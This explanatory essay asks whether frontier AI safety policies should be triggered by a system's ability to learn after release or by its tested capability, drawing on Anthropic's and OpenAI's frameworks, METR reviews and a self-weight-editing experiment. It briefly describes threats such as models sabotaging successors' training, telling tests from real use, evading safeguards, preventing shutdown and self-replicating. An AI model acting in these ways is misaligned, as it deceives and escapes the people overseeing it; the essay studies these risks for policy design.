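# Should AI risk frameworks be triggered by learning autonomy or by current capability?

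## What safety policies measure and what it means for a system to learn by itself

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish rules for deciding when a system is dangerous enough to need stronger protection. Under most of these rules, a developer tests a system before release and adds safeguards if it can do certain dangerous things. Some researchers object that a system that keeps learning after the test may change in ways the test didn't cover. They want developers to also consider the system's ability to learn without human direction.

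Suppose a company tests two coding assistants. The first finds software flaws that most professionals would miss, and it comes close to the level at which the company's rules require extra protection. Its developers have frozen it, so it won't change with use. The second fails nearly every hacking task the testers set, but it keeps learning after release, changing slightly each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

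If only test results count, the strong assistant gets the scrutiny and the weak one is released with ordinary precautions. Six months later, the strong assistant has not changed, but the old test can't show how the weak one has. It may have learned a good deal about breaking into computers from security researchers who used it for legitimate work, or it may have learned nothing of the kind, or got worse. The learning assistant comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), which follows two versions of an imaginary product called CodeBot, one frozen and one that keeps learning.

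A trigger here is a measured fact that requires a developer to evaluate again, add safeguards or stop. Should the weak assistant have triggered any of these on the day of the test?

### How a capability threshold works

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its most advanced models and deciding on safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a system reaches them.

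Developers first describe how a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. They then work out what the model would have to be able to do, and that capability becomes the threshold they test for. To find out what a determined misuser could get from the model, testers often use a version that does not refuse requests, give it tools, and sometimes train it further on the task. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must guard its files more closely against theft and restrict what users can get out of it. Most of the policies also include conditions for holding back a release if the safeguards are not ready.

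These thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that under the policies of three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reaching a threshold leads to stronger security and tighter controls on use.

The timing of repeat tests matters more for the weak assistant. In the policies that METR collected, the usual triggers for retesting are a new version, a major update, a set increase in the computing power behind a model, or an interval of three or six months. Most of these are developer actions or calendar dates, which makes sense for a product that changes only when its developer changes it.

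Some laws make a similar assumption. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if a model can gain abilities while in use, a measure taken at training time becomes a poorer guide to what the model can do.

### Why a frozen model needs one test per version

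A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. During training, developers run text and practice tasks through the network and alter the weights to improve its outputs. They then stop altering the weights before deploying the model to users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and argues that safety testing relies heavily on the freeze. Because the weights stay fixed, users get the same model that was tested, and an evaluation stays valid until the next version.

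*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, spells out the assumption behind snapshot evaluations, which test a system as it stands at one moment. Given the same input, a frozen system has the same odds of producing each possible output, no matter who asks or when, so a snapshot evaluation covers every copy for as long as the version lasts.

This saving is large, and it gives developers a reason to prefer frozen systems. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, describes the case for frozen systems as being that developers can test them exhaustively and catalogue their failures before anyone relies on them. It rejects this case because the world changes around a fixed system, which then either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. This argument has some force, but people who intervene to change a system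 also have an occasion to test it again, which they don't get when a system updates itself.

Freezing a model does not make the test reliable, so a dangerous model can still pass. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reliable testing before release has become harder, in part because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Developers have a technical reason for freezing weights too. When a neural network learns something new, the changes to its weights can overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this in toy models more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models. A model could lose its safety training this way, because its tendency to refuse a request for malware is stored in the same weights as its knowledge of programming.

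### Four levels of learning after release

Some systems on the market are not strictly frozen. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of learning after release, based on where the system stores what it learns, and contrast them with the frozen case.

| Level | What carries experience forward | How long it lasts | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No time at all | A translation tool that treats every sentence as its first |
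| In-context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that hears about a nut allergy and leaves nuts out of its recipes for the rest of the conversation |
| Storage-based | An external memory that the system writes and reads | Across sessions | A chatbot that still has the allergy on file next week |
| Parameter-based | The model's own parameters | Across sessions | A code-completion tool whose weights change with the suggestions programmers accept |

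The paper also expresses the difference formally, using *z*<sub>s,t</sub> for the system's internal state after turn *t* of session *s*. This state includes the conversation so far, any stored notes and the weights. The system draws its answer to an input *x* from the probability distribution *p*(· | *z*<sub>s,t</sub>, *x*). In a frozen system, the state stays at its starting value *z*<sub>0,0</sub>, so the distribution depends only on *x*. In the other cases, the same question can produce a different distribution of answers in June than in January, and two users' copies of the system can diverge.

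The system's state is too large and obscure to evaluate directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues use a behavioural profile instead. The profile covers the system's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). The system's trajectory is the path this profile takes over time as the system learns. Drift is the distance between its present behaviour and its behaviour at the last evaluation.

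Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay limits the term to changes to the weights and excludes memory features, because changes to the weights are much harder to undo. Someone can delete a harmful document from a chatbot's memory, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

The wider usage seems better for a trigger, although that difference is real. A coding agent that keeps adding to its notes on what worked last time behaves differently from the agent that the testers saw, even if its weights have not changed. The change matters if it lasts, so continual learning here means lasting change in a system's behaviour caused by its experience after release. In-context learning fits this definition least well because the next session starts from the tested state, although a model's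 safeguards can weaken within a single long session.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude two other kinds of change, the release of a new version and one-off further training at a user's request. In both, a person decides to change the system. The boundary is blurred in practice. Wilf-Townsend reported that in December 2025 the coding company Cursor was updating one of its models several times a day. Each update is technically a new version, but at that rate a rule requiring a full test of every version would be hard to follow.

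### What it takes to learn without people

The levels describe where a change is stored, not who controls the learning. An assistant whose weights change every hour may still follow a training procedure that engineers fully specified, including what counts as success.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) draw on cognitive science and describe learning in AI systems as "*outsourced* to human experts". Engineers collect and clean the data. They train a language model first to predict text and then, in a separate phase, to produce answers that people rate highly. They also check the scores and adjust the training recipe. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, may bang it at random, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions, or stop and imagine what else the toy could do, and moves between these without anyone arranging it.

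The paper names three abilities that animals have and current AI systems lack:

- selecting their own training data, so that the learner seeks out what it most needs to see;
- switching between ways of learning, for example from watching to trying;
- sensing their own performance, so that the learner can tell when it is failing and what to work on.

Learning autonomy is how much of its own learning a system runs without people. That learning consists of choosing experience, setting goals, judging results and deciding which changes to keep. Even the fully autonomous learner that Dupoux and colleagues sketch has a controller that stays fixed during its lifetime, and people still write the measure of success they use to choose between designs.

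A recent experiment shows that real cases can be mixed. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a way to run itself with and without a change. They blocked the usual training methods, so each change had to come from the model's own reasoning. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. A 9-billion-parameter model in the same family submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

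The large model diagnosed the fault, wrote the change and decided whether to submit it. People supplied the problems, grading, tools and goal, and their software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The fault was largely a failure to finish, and on one problem the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times. Fixing this falls short of acquiring a new and dangerous skill, but the experiment does show that a model's weights stay frozen because its developers keep them frozen.

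Dupoux and colleagues think that machines that learn fully autonomously, across as broad a range of tasks as children do, are probably decades away. The separate abilities could arrive much sooner in narrower form, and parts of some already exist. NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) reports that LeCun has since worked on a world model (a system that predicts the results of actions) that adjusts during planning when its surroundings differ from those in training.

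Two research traditions, self-play and open-endedness, aim at more of this autonomy. In self-play, a system produces its own opponents or problems and learns from the results, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from, so its learning has no natural endpoint such as winning at chess.

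### Acting alone, learning alone and building a successor

Many safety policies already use the word "autonomous", but usually to describe how a system acts rather than how it learns. For example, METR lists autonomous replication as a threat, in which a model copies itself across servers, manages its own deployment and earns money to keep itself running. An agent with frozen weights could do all of this for a week, keep no notes, and be no more capable at the end. Conversely, a program that masters a board game through self-play may learn with very little help but never act outside a simulation.

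Another threat on the same list is automated AI research, in which a model does the work of expert researchers and so speeds up the development of other models. OpenAI's name for its category, "AI Self-improvement", makes this easy to confuse with a system that learns. But the model that does the research usually does not change. The improvement appears in a successor, which the developer has to train and release, and a policy can require a test at that point. A system that learns in use improves without a new release at which a test could be required.

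The separation breaks down if a system can build its own replacement and deploy it without human involvement. The experiment by Fan and colleagues comes close to this. During a session, the model's own weights don't change while it edits a second set, and if it submits the edit, the edited version replaces it. One could describe this as a model that learns or as a model that builds a slightly better successor, and a policy that covered only one of these descriptions would have a gap.

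### Three positions on the trigger

Under the capability position, a developer should strengthen safeguards when tests show that a system can do something dangerous, regardless of how it gained the ability. Under the learning-autonomy position, a system's ability to run its own learning should also trigger stronger safeguards, even while its scores on dangerous tasks are low. Under the measured-change position, a system can be allowed to keep learning, but its developer must evaluate it again once its behaviour has changed by a set amount since the last evaluation.

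## The case for triggers based on current capability

Supporters of capability triggers argue that an AI system can help someone make a biological weapon only if it can do something the person can't, and that the harm is the same whether the system learned the skill in training or during use. On this view, the developer of the learning assistant that failed nearly every hacking task should treat it as a poor hacker for now. If it becomes a good hacker, a later test will show that, and the developer can add the stronger safeguards then.

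Supporters add that testers can measure capability by giving a model a task and scoring the result, and that others can repeat the test. Learning autonomy is harder to measure. Two careful evaluators could agree on how much the larger model in Fan and colleagues' experiment had improved but disagree about how autonomously it had learned, because people had set its goal.

A capability threshold is also tied to a specific threat, which makes it easier to choose a safeguard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes building a threat model for each area of risk and then setting "thresholds we can measure". A company worried about biological weapons can block questions about pathogens and guard its model files against theft. The right safeguard is less obvious for a model whose only known risk is that it learns. The company could switch the learning off, but if people buy the product because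 it learns, this would be more like a ban than a safeguard.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already set a trigger for a threat it did not yet understand well. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, which the company downgraded to a "checkpoint" in October 2024. Reaching a checkpoint leads to more evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards, but it doesn't automatically require stronger ones. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but later decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first chosen, did not call for the stronger standard. A supporter of capability triggers would expect a learning trigger to be downgraded too.

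### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current when it last updated its policy page on December 2. Version 3.4 contains four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons.

A model meets the lower weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. In response, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections.

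The higher weapons threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The policy uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline, so that the threshold does not rise as models improve.

A further threshold covers sabotage by misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that is moderately capable of pursuing goals on its own and of deception. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with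 the evidence about their safety.

The sabotage threshold fits the capability position awkwardly because it depends on reliance and access, which are not abilities. The same model could meet the threshold in one job and not in another. Anthropic lists it under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". Supporters of the capability position therefore can't dismiss a learning trigger just because it depends on how a company deploys a system, since a leading capability-based policy already has a trigger that depends on deployment.

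Reaching a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that under the policy's first version, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone, because if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. The company still promises to delay development in some circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

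### The automated research threshold

The fourth threshold matters most for systems that improve themselves. It covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates this ability only in AI research. The policy gives two ways to meet the threshold.

One trigger is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all of their work for $5 billion would qualify.

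The other requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall. Anthropic would compare the new rate with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

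The policy defines a doubled rate as two years of baseline progress in one year. Gains in AI multiply from year to year, so doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these give a 9-fold increase in effective scale:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years would give an 81-fold increase:

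9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the rate therefore means about an 81-fold increase in a single year, whereas doubling the yearly gain would give 18-fold. The policy also warns against confusing this with doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input may yield less than twice the progress.

In July 2026 Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is met only if the overall pace of progress rises. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace and AI tools restored it, the threshold would not be met, even though the tools doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the creation of the next, but it concedes that this has been difficult to turn into a working definition.

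If the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour, including by AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' tendencies, with outside review of the findings.

### How often Anthropic has to look again

Anthropic has changed both the timing of its assessments and the safety margin it allows.

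| | 2023 policy | October 2024 revision | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular assessment | Every three months | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements made after training | A risk report every three to six months |
| Safety margin | A sixfold scaling buffer | A case that the model is far enough from the threshold, with informal estimates of what further development would add | No figure |

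Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The buffer was meant to allow a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. In its 2024 account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. Even an accurate buffer would not have accounted for any ability that the weak coding assistant gained from its users, because such gains may require no increase in effective compute.

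Under version 3.4, each risk report covers every model on public release, so the learning assistant would come up for review again. But a report may describe the situation as of 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. A change that began the day after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in a published report.

Anthropic also has to publish an analysis between reports when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. A model that improves after release would not trigger this requirement, because the improvement is not a new deployment. Anthropic has to publish within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has analysed. This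 rule could cover an internal model that had improved through use, but only if someone noticed the improvement. The policy has no rule about learning after release and does not require Anthropic to retest a model because it has been learning.

A supporter of capability triggers can fairly call this a drafting problem. Anthropic could extend the rule for internal models to public ones by adding one sentence. But it would still need a way to decide when to test, and release dates and quarterly reports are not very good cues for testing a system that changes every day.

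### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, to focus on whether a model reaches "High" or "Critical". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on that revision, explains that High capability in biology or chemistry triggers tighter security and, for public release, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

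The revision also added research categories for abilities such as concealing capabilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown. Like Anthropic's checkpoint, these categories give a company a way to flag an ability that looks worrying before anyone has worked out exactly how it leads to harm. Learning without people would be an obvious ability to include.

OpenAI has since announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The case for capability triggers is most persuasive here because the threat was named, the level of ability was fixed in advance, and the company reported its doubt without waiting for proof.

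Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework belongs to the same family. It too ties stronger safeguards to its thresholds, as the MAIAM comparison found.

### Learning as one more capability

Supporters can argue that learning is itself a capability, so a developer can test for it and set a threshold for it, as for any other capability. They can give this answer to critics who say that capability thresholds miss weak systems that learn. For example, testers could let a coding assistant practise for a fixed time without human help, measure how much better it gets at breaking into computers, and require stronger safeguards if the gain is large enough.

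In developers' policies, "current capability" has always included some of what a model could do with more work. Developers already measure this when they train a model further on a dangerous task before testing it. Anthropic's 2024 policy revision went further by including informal estimates of how later research would affect a model's performance.

This reply is largely right, and a practice test of this kind might well have flagged the weak assistant. But the capability position loses some of its advantages by accepting it. A general talent for learning isn't tied to a single named threat, so a developer would have to repeat the practice test for weapons, hacking and every other threat on its list. A system might also learn quickly in one area and hardly at all in another.

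A bigger difficulty is that a model may be able to learn but have no opportunity to do so. The larger model in the experiment by Fan and colleagues improved itself because the researchers gave it access to its own weights. On an ordinary server, the same model would not change. A threshold on learning ability would apply equally to both cases, although only one involves a system that can change after the test. The developer creates this difference by deciding what the system may carry forward from one use to the next.

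A capability policy could also take account of this decision, much as Anthropic's sabotage threshold takes account of reliance and access. Its trigger would then depend on whether a system runs its own learning, which is most of what the critics want. The two sides would still disagree about where to set the level and how strong the response should be. A checkpoint that requires more frequent testing is much easier to defend than a rule that imposes the strongest safeguards on every system that learns.

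### Whether the research thresholds already cover self-improvement

Supporters also reply that the policies already cover the kind of self-improvement most likely to end in catastrophe, in which AI takes over AI research and each generation could arrive faster than the last. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk even months ahead, because recursive self-improvement might suddenly produce systems able to topple states. By comparison, a coding assistant that learns from its users seems a minor concern.

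The research thresholds are aimed at systems that build their successors, and they are set at a very high level of ability. They don't cover a deployed system that learns dangerous skills through use, though that is a minor concern by comparison. To meet Anthropic's replacement test, models must be able to do the work of every research scientist and engineer at one of the world's leading AI companies. An assistant that had learned to break into hospital networks could do serious damage long before it could do the job of even one of those researchers. Anthropic's pace test concerns overall progress in AI capabilities, which comes mostly through new models, so one deployed product that had changed through use would barely affect it.

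The research threshold also proved hard to apply in 2026, even to the case that Anthropic designed it for. On February 10 the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an earlier form of the threshold. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 or its predecessors already scored too close to the top on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic based its conclusion that the risk was very low mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

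Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the twofold threshold. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

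This review was part of a wider examination, for which METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR published the main results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

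On November 10 Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. An earlier version of the filing also acknowledged that Anthropic had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened.

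Supporters can take some encouragement from Anthropic, which declared the threshold met before any single model could replace its researchers. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models later that month. The stated reason was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, so it is unclear how much the threshold influenced the decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, also proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

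But the determination of November 10 was a forecast. Under a leading capability-based policy, Anthropic no longer waits for current capability on the threshold that matters most for self-improvement. It has a good reason, since by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. The same reasoning applies to a deployed system that is free to learn. If a developer may act on what it expects from its future models, it is hard to see why it should ignore how it expects a released model to change.

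### When the main protection is weakness

In October 2026 METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August report, on the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give its models good aims.

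The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

The review applies the capability position directly: harm requires ability, and the models did not have enough of it. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only while the models remain limited in the relevant ways. The developer of a frozen model controls when that might change by choosing when to release the next version. If a model keeps learning, the limitation could disappear between two assessments, and according to METR, the other protections may not be strong enough to prevent harm without it. The review did not study continual learning, so it is not evidence that this has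 happened.

Testers are also finding it harder to establish what the strongest models can't do. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the results could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its results fitted the existing trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

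Weak learning systems don't have this problem, which helps the case for capability triggers more than its critics tend to acknowledge. The coding assistant that fails nearly every hacking task is easy to measure, and its score has plenty of room to rise. Ordinary capability tests would probably reveal its progress if run often enough.

How often is enough depends on three quantities. Let *m* be the distance between a system's present ability and the threshold, *r* the fastest rate at which it could plausibly improve, and *T* the time between assessments. The developer will catch the system before it crosses the threshold only if

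*r* × *T* < *m*

For a frozen model, *r* is close to zero between versions, although better tools and prompts can raise what users get out of it. A long *T* therefore does little harm. Anthropic's policy sets *T* at up to six months for its regular reports and no longer gives a figure for *m*. If a system learns after release, the developer can't tell whether six months is too long without estimating *r*, which requires finding out how fast the system learns.

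## The case for triggers based on learning autonomy

Supporters of the learning-autonomy position don't want to rely on the next test to catch a system that improves by itself, because the test may come too late. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test shows what a system can do at the time of the test.
2. Some systems can become more capable afterwards without anyone deciding to change them.
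3. A system like this may become dangerous before anyone tests it again.
4. The developer should therefore take the system's power to learn into account when choosing safeguards, as well as its scores.

The weak coding assistant fits this argument well because it keeps learning, and the next risk report under a policy like Anthropic's could be six months away.

Critics dispute different premises. Supporters of capability triggers reply to premise 1 that testers can let a system practise before scoring it, so a good test already gives some idea of how the system will develop. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, also reject premise 1, but because they expect tests of very capable planning systems to miss dangerous tendencies that the systems already have. If Dupoux, LeCun and Malik are right that fully autonomous learning is probably decades away,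 premise 2 describes only narrow learners for now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts the most dramatic version of premise 3, in which a new kind of AI goes from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly.

Supporters of the measured-change position can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a developer could test more often. The argument has a gap here, since its conclusion follows only if frequent testing would be too slow or too expensive to catch the rise in capability in time. That depends on how fast the system improves.

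### How soon a weak system could become dangerous

Suppose a hypothetical system scores 20 on a test of hacking skill, and the company that assesses it every 90 days has set a threshold of 80. If the score doubles every 14 days, it reaches 80 on day 28, and the system is at or above the threshold for 62 days before the next assessment.

More generally, let *c* be the present score, *D* the dangerous threshold and *g* the exponential growth rate. After *t* days the score is *c* × e<sup>*gt*</sup>, so it reaches the threshold when

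*t* = ln(*D*/*c*) / *g*

Doubling every 14 days means *g* is ln(2)/14, or about 0.0495 per day. Dividing ln(80/20), which is about 1.386, by *g* gives 28 days. This calculation uses the earlier condition *r* × *T* < *m* with ability measured on a logarithmic scale, so the margin *m* is ln(*D*/*c*) and the rate *r* is *g*.

Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Starting score | Doubling time | Ceiling | Day the score reaches 80 |
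|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 days | None | 28 |
| 5 | 14 days | None | 56 |
| 20 | 60 days | None | 120 |
| 20 | 14 days | 60 | Never |

Starting with a much weaker system adds little time. A system with a quarter of the score needs only two more doublings, so it still crosses the threshold before the next assessment. Slower growth helps more. If the score doubled every 60 days, it would be about 57 at the assessment on day 90, and the company would have a month to act.

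The system with a ceiling of 60 never becomes dangerous by this measure, however long it runs. A company that gave it the strongest safeguards because it learns quickly would have wasted them.

Real growth must eventually level off. The formula for the original system gives a score of about 1,700 on day 90, which is impossible if the test is out of 100. If growth slows as the score approaches 100, following an S-shaped logistic curve with the same *g*, the system reaches the threshold on day 56 instead of day 28.

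An ordinary capability test measures only a system's starting level, but its rate of learning and its ceiling also matter, which is a good reason to look at learning as well. But we can't infer the rate or the ceiling just from knowing that a system can learn by itself, so a trigger that applied to every autonomous learner would treat all four systems in the table alike.

### A learner that starts weak and rises fast

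Some researchers expect a far steeper rise than the one in the example. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that someone will eventually find a different, fairly simple learning algorithm that can. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design as their ancestors on the savannah, who needed none of these things. Byrnes infers from this that a compact algorithm can learn almost anything.

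Byrnes compares this future system to AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games through self-play. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took little more. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, superintelligence will be between 0 and 30 person-years of research away. He estimates that the whole rise from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will take two years or less, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run could cover the impressive part within a week.

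Byrnes also gives a reason to distrust a low test score. A system that keeps learning "might not understand something when you test it" but could figure it out later.

Greenblatt replies in a comment on the essay that a weaker version of the new algorithm would come first. Developers would probably combine it with language models, which would make progress more gradual. He estimates that AlphaZero needed perhaps 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human to strongly superhuman play. He also expects someone with a large computing cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

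Byrnes answers that the early versions would not do anything impressive, because they would still lack essential parts. Another commenter compares this to copying a steam engine piece by piece, where the copy may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

Greenblatt's reply is persuasive about the field as a whole, since computers took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, but a single system can move much faster. Greenblatt notes that AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. He warns that such figures can make progress look misleadingly fast, and the final version used a larger network and trained for much longer. Still, a safety policy has to catch individual systems, and 25 hours is much shorter than a 90-day assessment cycle.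 However, Go is unusually easy to learn without people because it has exact rules and a clear winner.

Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids comparable to programming tools. That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026, mostly because of AI. The estimate doesn't refute his prediction of a different algorithm, but it makes language models more likely to have changed the world before anyone finds one.

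Byrnes's argument also supports a learning trigger less than it first seems to. He doubts that developers would release the new kind of AI before it became superintelligent, so a trigger that applied only at release would come too late. And if training needs very little computing power, tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI, and most would have no safety policy.

### Learning without a ceiling

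Researchers in open-endedness want to build systems that don't level off. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally define such a system in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies or aircraft designs, while an observer tries to predict the next one.

ℓ(*t*, *u*) is the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time *u* after watching only until time *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

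**Novelty:** if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a harder artifact to predict further ahead. For every *t* and every *u* > *t*, there is some later time *u*′ > *u* such that

𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *u*′)] > 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *u*)]

**Learnability:** watching for longer makes any given future artifact easier to predict. For every *t* < *t*′ < *u*,

𝔼[ℓ(*t*′, *u*)] < 𝔼[ℓ(*t*, *u*)]

A television showing random static is learnable at first, but it stops being novel once the observer has learned the overall pattern of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each change may surprise the observer, but the sequence isn't learnable because past channels don't help predict the next one.

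Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse would learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

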